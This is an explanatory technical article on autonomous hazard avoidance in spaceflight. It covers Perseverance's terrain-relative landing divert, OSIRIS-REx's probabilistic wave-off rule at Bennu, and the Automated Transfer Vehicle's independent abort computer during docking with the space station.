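| Error in calculated position | Columns that appear to be in reach | Chosen cell | Cell where the vehicle lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B to F | C2 (value 1) | C2 (value 1) |
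| 10 m east | C to G | C2 (value 1) | B2 (value 2) |
| 20 m east | D to H | G4 (value 2) | E4 (value 8) |

With the 10 m error, the software calculates the vehicle's position as E3 instead of D3. C2 still appears to be in reach, so the software still chooses it. From E3, C2 is two cells west and one north. The vehicle makes that move from its true position, D3, and lands on B2, which happens to be nearly as safe.

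The 20 m error makes C2 appear out of reach, so the software chooses G4, one cell east and one south of its calculated position. The vehicle is actually above D3, so the same move lands it on E4, one of the most dangerous cells on the map. Without a divert, it would have landed on D3, which has a value of 6.

An error therefore changes the chosen cell only if it moves the best cell out of the calculated reach or brings a better one into it. But every error shifts the actual landing point by the same distance in the opposite direction.

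On the real map, the second effect mattered more. A 40 m position error would have replaced only about 4% of the cells in a circle of 600 m radius, so the best cell would usually have stayed in reach, but the vehicle would still have landed 40 m from it. A good target therefore also needed safe ground around it. A map can allow for this by giving each cell the value of the worst ground within the expected landing error. With a 3 km error, the calculated region and the true one wouldn't have overlapped, so the scores would have been useless.

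### What would have happened without a valid position

According to Johnson's slides, the connection between the new system and the older one is simple and "does no harm", and the vehicle could "still land without TRN" (Terrain Relative Navigation). This was possible because the older system needed only a target to steer toward, not a position on the map.

In the hardest field tests, Air & Space reports, the vision system discarded position estimates that it rated as unreliable and restarted the calculation. At the vertical speeds in Johnson's list, the fall from 4,200 m to 2,300 m would take 17 to 32 seconds. Calculating a good position took about ten seconds, so there would usually have been time for a restart.

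If Perseverance still had no valid position when the back shell came off, it would most likely have carried out a maneuver similar to Curiosity's, which moved that vehicle sideways, away from its falling back shell and parachute. Perseverance would then have landed on whatever ground was there, safe or not. A descent diagram in *Making an Onboard Reference Map from MRO/CTX Imagery* (Cheng, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) marks a "divert maneuver without TRN" alongside Safe Target Selection.

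Before launch, Chen estimated the odds of a successful landing at a good location as about 85% without the new system and about 99% with it. These estimates were for one site, and no series of landings exists to check them against, but they help show the value of the default action. If the vision system had failed to produce a position in one descent in 100, and the vehicle then had an 85% chance of success, the overall risk of failure would have risen by only about 0.14 percentage points. If the vehicle had been unable to land without a position, the same failure rate would have added about one percentage point.

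The software would not have taken the default action if a wrong position had passed its checks. Such an error could do harm in a particular case, as in the example above, where it steered the vehicle from poor ground onto worse ground. On average, though, a large error might have been no worse than having no position at all. The target would have been unrelated to the real hazards, so the vehicle would in effect have landed at random, much as it would have without the system. The software made such an error less likely by requiring several matches in each picture and agreement among them.

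### The landing of 18 February 2021

Perseverance entered the atmosphere at 20:36:50 UTC and landed at 20:43:49, according to *Mars 2020 Perseverance Trajectory Reconstruction and Performance from Launch through Landing*. Because of the signal delay, controllers learned of the atmospheric entry about four minutes after the rover had landed.

The team had expected to land on flat ground near the middle of the ellipse. Johnson later told Fierce Electronics that wind had blown the vehicle southeast while it was on the parachute. The landing coordinates fit this account. *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (Way, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) gives the landing point as 18.44463° north, 77.45088° east. Cheng, Ansar and Johnson (2021), in a paper with the same title as the 2018 slides, give 18.4663° north, 77.4298° east for the site, which is probably the center of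 the planned ellipse. The actual landing point is about 1.7 km southeast of there.

The divert could cover at most 600 m, so at least 1.1 km of that distance must have come from the wind and other errors earlier in the descent. The software chose from the cells still within reach. Johnson said that the safest site was "quite a ways" from the intended target, though still acceptable. The rover landed on ground with some small rocks, and there were large, sharp boulders nearby.

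It landed about 5 m from the chosen target, half the width of a cell on the map. Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, compare this with the requirement and with their own estimates:

| Landing accuracy | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Requirement | within 60 m |
| Best estimate before landing | 33 m |
| Estimate from flight data after landing | 8.53 m or better |
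| Distance from pictures of the landed rover | 5 m |

The team had divided the 60 m among three kinds of error. Targeting error covered mistakes in the maps, the landmark matching and the choice of target. Knowledge error covered drift in the state estimate between the last position from the vision system and touchdown. Control error was the difference between the planned path and the path the vehicle flew. The 5 m combines all three, so it doesn't directly measure the vision system's accuracy. Two larger errors could have cancelled each other out, but the estimate from flight data makes this less likely, because the team calculated the separate contributions and got a similarly small total.

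Landing within 5 m of the chosen point is much better evidence that the system worked than landing safely is. Chen estimated that the rover would have had an 85% chance of landing safely without the system, so its survival is weak evidence that the new software helped. But a vehicle with a 3 km uncertainty in its position would almost never land that close by luck.

The result is less informative about how accurate the next landing would be. If 99% of landings should fall within 33 m of the target, and the errors follow a bell curve in each direction, about one landing in ten would come within 5 m. Under that assumption, Perseverance's result would be good, but not good enough to show that the estimate before landing was too cautious.

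### Detecting hazards during the descent

Some lunar landers look for hazards as they descend instead of relying on a stored hazard map. Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost Mission 1 landed on Mare Crisium, a lunar plain, on 2 March 2025. Firefly says in *Firefly Blue Ghost Mission 1 to the Moon* that the lander measured its position by matching terrain and identified craters, slopes and rocks. Its software then selected the final target within a landing zone that people had chosen.

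CBS News reports that the Blue Ghost lander slowed from about 3,800 to 90 miles per hour (6,100 to 145 km/h) and moved into position above the site. It then analyzed the terrain and descended on eight small thrusters, at about 1 m/s for the last 9 m or so. Firefly Aerospace reports in *Firefly’s Blue Ghost lunar lander softly touched down in Mare Crisium* that the lander touched down inside its 100-meter target. FOX Weather's *Firefly's Blue Ghost begins operations on the Moon after upright lunar landing* reports that Ray Allensworth, the company's spacecraft program director, said the lander had avoided two hazards on the way. This is the operator's own claim, and we can't tell from a safe landing whether either hazard would have damaged the lander.

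A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. That delay was a smaller obstacle to having a person choose where to land than the time they would have needed to study the terrain data while the lander used up fuel.

With live detection, the lander measures hazards relative to itself, so an error in its estimated position on the Moon doesn't shift them as it would with a stored map. In the grid example, a 20 m error would no longer send the lander to E4. Live detection can also find rocks too small to show in pictures from orbit.

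The drawback of live hazard detection is that people can't inspect the hazard map before the vehicle uses it. At Jezero, JPL's scientists could question any cell of the map months in advance. With live detection, people can still set the landing zone and the rock sizes and slopes to avoid, but the software has only seconds to apply those rules to ground that people may never have seen in such detail. It may waste fuel diverting around a shadow that it mistakes for a crater, and if it misses a boulder, the lander has no second source to correct the error.

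Shadows are a particular problem near the Moon's poles, where the Sun is low and even small features cast long, changing shadows. One solution is lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and doesn't need sunlight. Astrobotic plans to use a lidar hazard detector on its Griffin lander at the lunar south pole. According to NASA's *Enabling landers to autonomously identify the safest sites to touch down*, an early version selected a safe landing site in a flight test in November 2024, and a test in March 2026 combined the detector with a navigation and control system.

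Live detection may be the only option for a first landing on Jupiter's moon Europa. Johnson told Air & Space that engineers might have to design and launch a lander before an orbiter had taken detailed pictures of the surface. They would then have no hazard map to approve before launch.

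## The OSIRIS-REx rule for refusing contact

OSIRIS-REx's software could use its hazard map only to accept or refuse the point the spacecraft was heading for, whereas Perseverance's could pick a better one. The team devised this rule and installed it with a software patch after the spacecraft reached Bennu.

### A target smaller than the aiming error

Before launch, scientists had studied Bennu only from Earth. They found that its surface warmed and cooled at a rate similar to that of fine-grained ground on Earth, so the team expected large areas of "beach-like terrain", as Burns and Lauretta put it. They designed the sampling head to take in pieces up to 2 cm across and the guidance system to deliver it within 25 m of a chosen point. In simulations, the original guidance met that requirement anywhere on Bennu with more than 20% to spare.

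Pictures taken after the spacecraft arrived in late 2018 showed boulders almost everywhere. Berry and colleagues reported in 2020 that the largest hazard-free areas were no more than 8 m in radius. NASA's *TAG Event* (2020) gives a matching diameter of 16 m for Nightingale, the chosen site. (TAG stands for touch-and-go, the mission's name for its brief contact with the surface.) Burns and Lauretta, looking back in 2025, give a radius of only 4 m. They don't explain the difference, which may reflect a stricter view of what counted as a hazard.

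On either figure, the original accuracy was nowhere near good enough. The simulations before launch had given a spread of touchdown points of 17 to 20 m (3-sigma). By the time of the 2020 paper, the team had cut this to 8.12 m at Nightingale. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally large in every direction, this is how often the spacecraft would touch down outside a clear circle:

| Spread of touchdown points (3-sigma) | Outside a 25 m radius | Outside an 8 m radius | Outside a 4 m radius |
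|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m, the largest estimate before launch | 0.1% | 49% | 84% |
| 8.12 m, the 2020 estimate for Nightingale | practically never | 1.3% | 34% |

These percentages overstate the danger, because not all the ground outside the clear circle was hazardous. But the mission required the chance of unsafe contact to be no more than 1%, and even the better aim and the larger circle didn't guarantee that.

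Much of the improvement in aim came from replacing cautious assumptions with measurements from the flight. The old estimates had allowed for a failed thruster, but the new ones assumed that every thruster worked, so the team would have had to redo them if one had failed. The navigators also modeled very small forces on the spacecraft, including the pressure of sunlight and the push from its radio antenna. This cut the uncertainty in its position along the orbit, at departure for the surface, from 52.6 to 20.6 m (3-sigma).

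The original abort check was too crude for such a site. It tested only whether the predicted contact point was within a set distance of the site's center, because the designers had meant it to catch failures that sent the spacecraft far off course. No single distance works well when hazards are unevenly placed. Suppose the nearest boulder is 3 m east of the center and the ground to the west is clear for 8 m. A limit of 3 m would reject good touchdowns to the west, while a limit of 8 m would allow a touchdown on the boulder.

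### Natural Feature Tracking

The guidance system had to change along with the abort check. *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*, by Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues, describes the original plan, in which a formula the team had fitted to simulated descents would turn two lidar distance measurements into corrections to the burns. But a distance to the surface does not directly measure how far the spacecraft has strayed sideways. Over rough ground, the measured height would also jump as the beam crossed boulders. The team also worried that Bennu's mixture of dark and light surfaces would upset the circuit that adjusted the lidar's sensitivity.

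The spacecraft already carried a replacement, a camera-based system called Natural Feature Tracking, which made Nightingale reachable. The team had added it as a backup during development, partly because the supplier was late in delivering the lidar.

Natural Feature Tracking estimated the spacecraft's position and velocity by comparing pictures of Bennu with a stored catalog of terrain patches. *The Use of Digital Terrain Models for Natural Feature Tracking* (2022) describes these patches as three-dimensional models, which the team built by stereophotoclinometry. This method works out a surface's shape from its shading in many pictures taken from different angles and in different light. To get sharp enough pictures of Nightingale, the team flew the spacecraft past it at distances of 1 km, 620 m and finally 250 m.

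During the descent, the software used its latest state estimate to predict where each patch would appear in the next picture. It then rendered a synthetic image of the patch as it should look from the estimated position and searched the real picture for the best match. Each match gave a residual, as in Deep Impact's navigation, and a Kalman filter like Perseverance's combined the residuals from many patches to correct the estimated position and velocity.

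Perseverance's flat reference map depended on its shadows matching those in the camera images. Software can redraw a three-dimensional model for different lighting and viewing angles. OSIRIS-REx used such a model four months before Perseverance landed on Mars. According to *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* (Norman, Miller and colleagues, 2022), no earlier spacecraft had guided itself to a planetary surface using natural terrain and its own optical navigation system.

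*Ground Testing of Digital Terrain Models* (2022) reports that models with topography alone didn't produce reliable matches in ground tests. Variation in albedo, the natural lightness or darkness of the surface, also mattered a great deal. Bennu's patchy surface had raised concerns about the lidar, but it therefore helped the cameras. Mario, Miller and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Performance of the Autonomous Navigation* that the catalog was still awkward to test because the team had few suitable pictures.

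A drawback of the switch was that the software had to infer the spacecraft's height from images, because the processor couldn't run Natural Feature Tracking and the guidance lidar at the same time. This required models of the site with millimeter-scale detail, mainly to predict the time of contact. Getzandanner and colleagues recommend that future missions use images and lidar together.

### From orbit to the last check

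The spacecraft began its descent from an orbit about 1 km from Bennu's center. The table follows the plan in the OSIRIS-REx mission's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020), with heights from Berry and colleagues.

| Time before contact | Height above the site | Event | What the onboard software could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h 21 min | in orbit | Orbit departure burn | Nothing |
| 2 h 56 min | descending | Natural Feature Tracking starts taking pictures | Its own state estimate |
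| 23 min | just above 125 m | Software predicts its position and speed at Checkpoint | The two remaining burns |
| 22 min | 125 m | Checkpoint burn, 66 seconds | – |
| 11 min | 50 m | Matchpoint burn, 10 seconds | – |
| 9 min | below 50 m | Software predicts the contact point | Its own prediction |
| about 50 s | 5 m | Hazard-map check | Continue or wave off |

Because the orbit departure burn couldn't be very accurate, the spacecraft might be 50 m (3-sigma) ahead of or behind its planned position when it reached Checkpoint. Natural Feature Tracking could measure that error to about 2 m, and the software then corrected both burns in proportion to it.

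It had to correct both because fixing a position error creates a velocity error. Suppose the software calculated that the spacecraft would be 18 m too far north at Checkpoint. To remove that error over the next ten minutes, the Checkpoint burn would have to add a southward speed of about 3 cm per second. If the Matchpoint burn didn't then cancel this speed, the spacecraft would still be moving south at touchdown, faster than its design limit of 2 cm per second for that kind of error.

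The Matchpoint burn slowed the descent and matched the spacecraft's sideways motion to the rotation of the surface below. It was the last correction, so for the final 11 minutes, new pictures could improve the prediction of the touchdown point, but the software could no longer change it.

Waiting until 5 m made the predicted contact point much more accurate. An error of 3 mm per second in the estimated sideways speed, about what the team expected at Checkpoint, shifts the predicted point by nearly 4 m over the remaining 22 minutes. With 50 seconds left, the same error shifts it by only 15 cm. An earlier check would have had to allow for more uncertainty, so it would have rejected more safe touchdowns, while one much closer to the ground would have left the thrusters less room to stop the descent.

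### What made ground hazardous

The spacecraft touched Bennu with a sampling head at the end of a long arm, so contact could tip it to one side. Burns and Lauretta explain that in a refined analysis covering many kinds of surface, the worst tilt was 25 degrees from vertical. At that angle, the spacecraft might hit a nearby boulder during contact or while backing away.

Backing away was dangerous because a tilted spacecraft moves sideways as it climbs. If it leans by 25 degrees and its thrusters push along its axis, it moves 47 cm sideways for every meter it climbs. This can put it on course to hit a boulder that poses no threat to an upright spacecraft.

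The hazard map therefore marked places where contact could lead to damage, so even a smooth patch of fine gravel could count as hazardous if there was a tall rock beside it. The team had earlier set a separate safety limit on the slope of the ground, but relaxed it when they adopted the new maps.

Berry and colleagues' published maps covered only tipping over and backing away. They planned to add rocks that could damage the sampling head, and warned that this might lower the estimated chances of success. The rule also used only the spacecraft's predicted touchdown location, not its speed. This was reasonable at Nightingale, where the team expected errors of about 7 mm per second in both horizontal and vertical speed, roughly a third of what the spacecraft could tolerate.

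### The wave-off rule

At a height of 5 m, the software had a predicted contact point and an uncertainty for it. Together these define a probability distribution, a smooth hill of probability with its peak at the predicted point. The software added up the part of the hill that covered hazardous ground:

*q* = ∬ *f*(*x*, *y*) *h*(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*

Here *f*(*x*, *y*) is the probability density for contact at a point on the surface, and *h*(*x*, *y*) is 1 where the map marks a hazard and 0 elsewhere. The result, *q*, is the probability of unsafe contact on this descent. If *q* exceeded the preset threshold, the software started the back-away burn early.

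Burns and Lauretta describe the rule more loosely, as a test of whether the predicted contact point fell in a hazardous area. The full calculation could also reject a point outside any hazardous area if a hazard was close enough and the prediction was uncertain enough.

A straight boundary between safe and hazardous ground makes the rule easy to work through by hand. With Berry and colleagues' uncertainty of 1.27 m (3-sigma), one standard deviation is 0.423 m. If the predicted point is on the safe side, at a distance *d* from the edge, the chance of unsafe contact is

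*q* = Φ(−*d* / 0.423)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. At 1.0 m from the edge, *d* is 2.36 standard deviations, and 0.9% of the curve lies beyond that distance. The table also shows what the software would do with a threshold of 0.5%. That threshold is only an illustration, because the 0.5% in the mission's papers describes a different quantity.

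| Distance from predicted point to hazard edge | Chance of unsafe contact | Result with a 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | Wave-off |
| 0.5 m | 12% | Wave-off |
| 1.0 m | 0.9% | Wave-off |
| 1.09 m | 0.5% | Boundary between the two |
| 1.27 m | 0.13% | Continue |
| 2.0 m | 0.0001% | Continue |

With these numbers, the rule adds a buffer of about 1.09 m along the edge of every large hazard. The buffer takes up a larger share of a smaller site. Ignoring the curve of its edge, a clear circle of 8 m radius would lose a quarter of its area, and a circle of 4 m radius would lose nearly half.

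The width of the buffer depends on the uncertainty that the software calculates during the descent. The 1.27 m figure was deliberately cautious and used for choosing a site, while the flight software used its own value. If the uncertainty were twice as large, the buffer would grow to 2.18 m. A predicted point 1.5 m from the edge would then have a 3.8% chance of unsafe contact and trigger a wave-off, though the software would have accepted it with the smaller uncertainty. Poor pictures or bad matches could therefore cause a wave-off even with the threshold unchanged. The original distance check did not account for this uncertainty.

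The rule works only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. Suppose the software calculates a standard deviation of 0.423 m when the true value is twice that. At 1.09 m from the edge, it would put the chance of unsafe contact at 0.5%, but the real chance would be about 10%. The mistake would not show up in the hazard map or the threshold. The rule's safety therefore depended on the terrain models people built long before the descent, and on their estimates of how well the software could match them.

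### Four colors on the map

Berry and colleagues applied the rule in advance to each small area of the map and colored the area according to what the software would do if it predicted contact there.

| Color | Software's response | Condition of the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Wave-off | Potential hazard |
| Yellow | Wave-off | Safe in itself, but too close to a red area |
| Green | Continue | Free of hazards |
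| Pink | Continue | Hazard too small to trigger a wave-off |

The yellow areas are the buffer from the worked example. In the pink areas, the software would continue even though the map shows a known hazard, because it uses a probability threshold. A small hazard covers only a small part of the probability hill, even when it lies directly under the peak.

The threshold determines how small a hazard must be for the software to continue. For a round hazard of radius *r*, centered on the predicted contact point, the chance of hitting it is 1 − e^(−*r*²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. With the 1.27 m uncertainty and the illustrative threshold of 0.5%, the hazard would have to be less than about 8 cm across. With a threshold of 3%, it could be about 21 cm across. Raising the threshold therefore narrows the yellow buffer and lets larger hazards turn pink.

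Removing the pink areas would require a threshold close to zero. Because a bell curve never quite reaches zero, the yellow buffer would then cover much of the site, and the software would reject many touchdowns that were almost certainly safe. The team instead accepted a small, known chance of unsafe contact.

### Two percentages that are easy to confuse

The 0.5% in Berry and colleagues' analysis need not equal the onboard threshold. The 0.5% is the total chance of unsafe contact for the whole site, across all the descents that might happen given the spread in where the spacecraft could arrive. The onboard threshold applies to one descent, when the software can predict fairly well where that descent will end.

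Suppose a spacecraft could make 1,000 descents to the same site. In 900 of them, the predicted contact point is far from any hazard and the chance of unsafe contact is practically zero. In the other 100, the chance is 3% each. Software with a threshold just above 3% would continue every time, and about three descents, or 0.3% of the total, would end in unsafe contact. That rate is about a tenth of the onboard threshold.

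If the calculated probabilities are right, an onboard threshold of 0.5% would keep the total chance of damage for the site below 0.5%, because no descent that continued could have a higher chance of damage and most would have a much lower one. The threshold would have to be higher for the total to reach 0.5%. Burns and Lauretta blur the distinction between the threshold and the total when they write that their maps use "a 0.5% threshold for likelihood of spacecraft damage". Berry and colleagues explain more clearly that they worked back from the total to the threshold for each site.

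With the map colored, the team could calculate the chance of success at a site. They combined the colors with the expected spread of touchdown points, which gave the probability of arriving at each small area. Adding up the red and yellow areas gives the chance of a wave-off, and adding up the pink ones gives the chance of unsafe contact. Everything else counts as a success:

*P*(success) = 1 − *P*(wave-off) − *P*(unsafe)

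Burns and Lauretta put the chance of a wave-off at Nightingale at less than 8%. With a 0.5% chance of unsafe contact, the chance of success was at least 91.5%. "Success" here means only safe contact with the surface. It leaves out the chance of collecting enough material, which was the main reason for choosing Nightingale over Osprey, a safer site.

The formula also changed the safety requirement for a site. Nearly all possible touchdown points had previously needed to fall on safe ground, but now some could fall among boulders, as long as the software rejected enough of those descents. Nearly all of the 8.5% of descents that might fail at Nightingale would end with the spacecraft flying away undamaged, though its thrusters might disturb the site.

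Without the check, the risk of unsafe contact would have been much higher. If 8% of descents were heading for red or yellow areas, and only one in eight of those ended in unsafe contact, those contacts alone would have used up the whole 1% allowance. Getzandanner and colleagues consider both the patch and the new guidance essential to sampling safely at Nightingale.

### The descent of 20 October 2020

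After two rehearsals, OSIRIS-REx left orbit for the surface on 20 October 2020. During the descent, the software kept updating its estimate of how likely a wave-off was. The team on Earth followed these estimates with a delay of more than 18 minutes.

Getzandanner and colleagues report that the software calculated a 0% probability of unsafe contact, so the spacecraft continued past 5 m. This figure was presumably rounded, since a bell curve never reaches zero, and it doesn't imply an extraordinary margin. With the 1.27 m uncertainty, the probability falls below 0.05% once the nearest large hazard is 1.4 m from the predicted contact point.

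The spacecraft touched down within 1 m of its target. Norman and colleagues report that it made contact 3.5 cm from the point the software had predicted and 1.4 seconds from the predicted time. At 10 cm per second, that timing error corresponds to about 14 cm in height. The height error was unsurprisingly larger than the sideways error, because the software had no lidar measurements.

The 3.5 cm result suggests that the 1.27 m uncertainty was too cautious for this descent. If one standard deviation had been 42 cm in each direction, a prediction that close would happen only about once in 300 attempts. Berry and colleagues had called the figure conservative and expected to improve on it. But one contact can't establish the true uncertainty. The predicted and measured positions might also share an error, if the team located the contact point with the same terrain models that the software used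 for its prediction.

Norman and colleagues also found that every feature matched its picture well above the minimum score and that the residuals were small throughout. Small residuals show that the features were correctly placed relative to one another, but they wouldn't reveal a shift of the whole catalog relative to the hazard map. Such a shift could have caused the same kind of trouble as a misaligned map on Perseverance. The touchdown within 1 m of the target is better evidence against a large shift.

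The flight tested the prediction more thoroughly than the threshold. The calculated chance was 0%, so any reasonable threshold would have given the same result, and the touchdown doesn't indicate whether the team set the threshold well.

The ground seems to have done surprisingly little to slow the spacecraft, leaving the back-away burn to do most of the stopping. NASA reports that the sampling head appeared to crush some of the porous rock beneath it on contact. One second later, the spacecraft released nitrogen gas to stir up material, and contact lasted about six seconds in total. The head sank nearly 50 cm before the thrusters reversed the spacecraft's motion, according to *Precision at 200 Million Miles*, an account by KinetX, the company that navigated the mission. At its arrival speed of 10 cm per second, the spacecraft would have covered 60 cm in six seconds with nothing in its way.

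The hazard map used the shapes of boulders and slopes to mark where the spacecraft might tip into something or strike it on the way out. It didn't estimate how deep the sampling head would sink at any particular spot, and images from orbit couldn't have provided that estimate directly. The calculated 0% referred to boulders near the contact point. A soft surface could also have been dangerous, by letting the spacecraft sink further before it backed away. The timing and strength of the back-away burn protected against that.

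## The Automated Transfer Vehicle and its independent abort computer

OSIRIS-REx used the same state estimate to steer toward Bennu and to decide whether to abort, so one bad estimate could have caused errors in both, though only the spacecraft was at risk. The Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), which weighed about 20 tonnes, docked itself to a space station with people inside. Its designers gave the final abort decision to an independent monitor, a separate computer that checks the main one and can override it with a simple safe action.

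Five ATVs flew to the International Space Station between 2008 and 2015. *Atv Jules Verne*, an account of the first flight by the ESA engineer De Pasquale, describes a vehicle about 10 m long with solar arrays spanning 22 m. The ATV docked at the rear of Zvezda, a Russian module, at about 7 cm per second, with about as much kinetic energy as a 1 kg weight dropped from 5 m.

The ATV had four main engines of 490 newtons each, which could also push the station once the vehicle had docked. If one of them had fired by mistake 11 m from the station, and the vehicle hadn't rotated, it would have hit the station about 27 seconds later, at roughly ten times the normal speed and with more than a hundred times the energy. Neither the crew nor the control center could fly the ATV by hand, so nobody could have steered it away.

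### Safe after two failures

According to Beskow, in *The ESA Automated Transfer Vehicle*, the ATV had to keep all its functions after a single failure, so that it could still complete its mission, and not endanger anyone after any two failures.

In 2013, the fourth ATV lost a complete chain of its propulsion system during the first burn of the approach because of a faulty pressure sensor. The vehicle switched to a different set of thrusters and finished the rendezvous.

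The OSIRIS-REx team worked to a 1% chance of unsafe contact, whereas the ATV's designers mainly counted failures, so they didn't have to estimate how likely each one was. They also had a target of 99% reliability for docking, but ESA's *Safety and autonomy make the ATV unique* (2005) describes such targets as "essentially guidelines".

When three computers run the same program, a majority vote can overrule one with a broken circuit, but it can't catch a programming error, because all three have it. Protecting against that kind of shared failure requires a backup with a different design.

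### Zones and hold points

When Europe and Japan proposed cargo vehicles for the station in the mid-1990s, its planners needed safety rules that could apply to any design. *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come* (Lane, 2015), a NASA presentation, describes the resulting approach ellipsoid around the station. The partners could still design their own trajectories, and the ellipsoid provided clear boundaries for judging safety margins. Engineers analyzed the approach corridors in advance. The scheme also called for a trajectory that stays safe for 24 hours, presumably to give people a day to respond if a vehicle lost its engines.

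According to The Planetary Society's *International Space Station approach zones*, the ellipsoid measures 4 by 2 km and surrounds a keep-out sphere "200 meters wide". The 200 m figure is more likely the sphere's radius, since the ATV's last stop before its final approach was 249 m from the station. Lane explains that a larger ellipsoid gives more safety margin but takes up more space.

The ATV paused at a series of hold points on the way in. Clark (2008), in *Jules Verne gets clearance for approach and docking*, gives the planned timeline for the first docking, on 3 April 2008:

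| Position relative to the station | Planned arrival (GMT) | Planned departure (GMT) | Navigation on the next leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 km behind and 5 km below | 10:33 | no long stop | GPS |
| 3.5 km behind | 12:05 | 12:37 | GPS |
| 249 m behind | about 13:17 | 13:54 | Lasers |
| 19 m from the port | about 14:15 | – | Lasers |
| 11 m from the port | about 14:33 | about 14:38 | Lasers |
| Docked | 14:41 | – | – |

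Before giving the "go" for the next leg, controllers in Toulouse checked that the vehicle was within the position limits that ESA, NASA and the Russian side had agreed in joint flight rules. At 249 m, for example, the rules allowed it to be up to 7.5°, or about 33 m, off the approach line. In a rehearsal three days before the first docking, the vehicle stayed within 0.5°, or about 2 m.

People had also decided in advance how to respond to a long list of failures. Beskow describes a 14-volume reference work, with contributions from controllers, designers and astronauts, that set out who would do what in each case.

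A "go" only released the next stored sequence of commands, which ESA's *Flight operations* calls an Onboard Mission Plan, and the vehicle flew itself. Without a "go", it would presumably have stayed where it was.

Between 39 km and 249 m from the station, the ATV compared signals from its own GPS receivers with those from the station's receivers. Both sets contained much the same atmospheric errors, which cancelled out and gave a relative position accurate to within 5 m. The software then calculated pairs of burns to reach each hold point.

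GPS became less reliable near the station because signals could bounce off its structure. From 249 m, the vehicle navigated with a videometer, a camera that photographed laser light returning from reflectors on Zvezda. The pattern of bright spots gave the distance and direction of the port and, at close range, its orientation. The ATV slowed as it approached, following a stored profile of speed against distance. Over the last 20 m, it also had to follow the docking port as the station slowly swayed.

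The last "go" covered only 11 m. At 7 cm per second, that took less than three minutes.

### The main computers and the first monitor

The main computer consisted of three identical computers that checked one another. Their software could isolate failed equipment elsewhere on the vehicle and switch to a spare. These functions required about half a million lines of code in the main computer alone.

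A second function, Flight Control Monitoring, checked the ATV's path while the main software controlled the flight. Close to the station, it used a different sensor, the telegoniometer, which measured the travel time of laser pulses. The function compared the vehicle's position with the approach corridor, and its closing speed with the stored profile. If the path was unsatisfactory, it could send the ATV away into a parking orbit.

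ESA astronaut Jean-François Clervoy, an adviser to the program, compared this arrangement to a captain flying an aircraft while a co-pilot checks the course. But he told ESA that the redundancy was incomplete, because the two functions ran partly on the same hardware. Their sensors also overlapped. Both kinds of laser sensor used reflectors on Zvezda, and *ATV GNC flight performance and lessons learned* (2018) lists contamination of the target pattern among the unforeseen conditions that could affect navigation.

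### A corridor check worked through

ESA's *Final approach of ATV towards ISS takes place in a predefined rendezvous* (2006) describes the corridor as a virtual funnel that narrows toward the station. De Pasquale gives its angle for the final approach as 4°, without specifying whether that is the angle on each side of the center line or the full width. For a simple cone ending at the docking port, the permitted sideways offset is

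*y* = *d* tan *θ*

where *d* is the distance to the port and *θ* is the permitted angle on each side. At two distances, this gives:

| Distance to the port | Permitted offset if 4° applies on each side | Permitted offset if 4° is the full width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 7.0 m | 3.5 m |
| 20 m | 1.4 m | 0.7 m |

A vehicle 1 m to the left of the center line is only 0.6° off at 100 m, so it passes whether 4° is the limit on each side or the full width of the corridor. If it flies straight ahead without correcting the offset, it is 2.9° off at 20 m. It would still pass if the limit were 4° on each side, but it would already have failed if 4° were the full width. With 4° on each side, it would leave the corridor at about 14 m.

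A fixed angle therefore allows a large offset far from the port, where there is still room to correct it, and only a small one near the port. A perfect cone would be too strict at the end, because the docking mechanism could accept an offset of 10 cm and a cone with 4° on each side would allow less than that within the last 1.4 m. The real limit presumably stopped narrowing before contact.

The first ATV flew well inside these limits. De Pasquale reports that it was less than 10 cm off the approach line by the time it was 12 m from the port, where the wider cone would have allowed 84 cm.

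### The Monitoring and Safing Unit

The last layer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit, was almost entirely separate from the others. Clervoy called it "a satellite inside a satellite" in ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006). It had its own computers, software, batteries, trajectory sensors and thrusters, but shared the vehicle's structure and propellant with the main system.

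The unit contained two identical computers. One was in control, and the other monitored its health and was ready to take over. Once the lead computer started an avoidance maneuver, the backup disabled itself, which would have kept the two from issuing conflicting commands.

During the approach, the unit constantly compared the vehicle's position and the main computer's performance with stored data. A failure of the main computer or vehicle movements that endangered the station could trigger the unit. The main computer could therefore lose control of the vehicle for flying the wrong path, even if it appeared to be working perfectly. ESA gives no numerical values for these abort thresholds. The control center and the crew could also trigger the unit by command.

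The abort computer always followed the same sequence. It first isolated the main system, because a faulty main computer might otherwise have kept firing thrusters and interfered with the abort. It then commanded the collision avoidance maneuver, a preset burn that moved the vehicle away from the station. Finally, it turned the ATV toward the Sun so that the solar panels could supply power, and the vehicle entered a minimal "survival" mode to wait for controllers.

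ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) reports a 200-second burn when the first ATV tested the maneuver far from the station. De Pasquale gives the change in speed as 5.5 m/s, against the vehicle's direction of travel.

Because the ATV approached from behind, slowing down moved it away from the station. But slowing down also dropped it into a lower orbit, where it travelled around the Earth faster. Assuming an instantaneous burn and a circular station orbit at 337 km, an ATV starting near the docking port would first fall about 2.3 km behind the station, then pass nearly 7 km below it about 18 minutes after the burn. One orbit later, it would be about 90 km ahead and still pulling away.

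Even if the unit had failed immediately after the maneuver, the ATV would therefore have stayed clear without a second burn for at least the first several orbits.

The 2008 test showed that the unit could take control and carry out the burn. It was weaker evidence that the unit would detect a dangerous approach, because the vehicle was far from the station and nothing had gone wrong. The unit did not need to intervene during the approach on the first docking flight.

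### Why the last layer did so little

A more capable backup might have repaired the fault and completed the docking, but it would have had to identify what had failed and which equipment still worked when the vehicle's condition was least certain. To leave, the unit needed only the vehicle's position and orientation, and enough working thrusters of its own for one burn.

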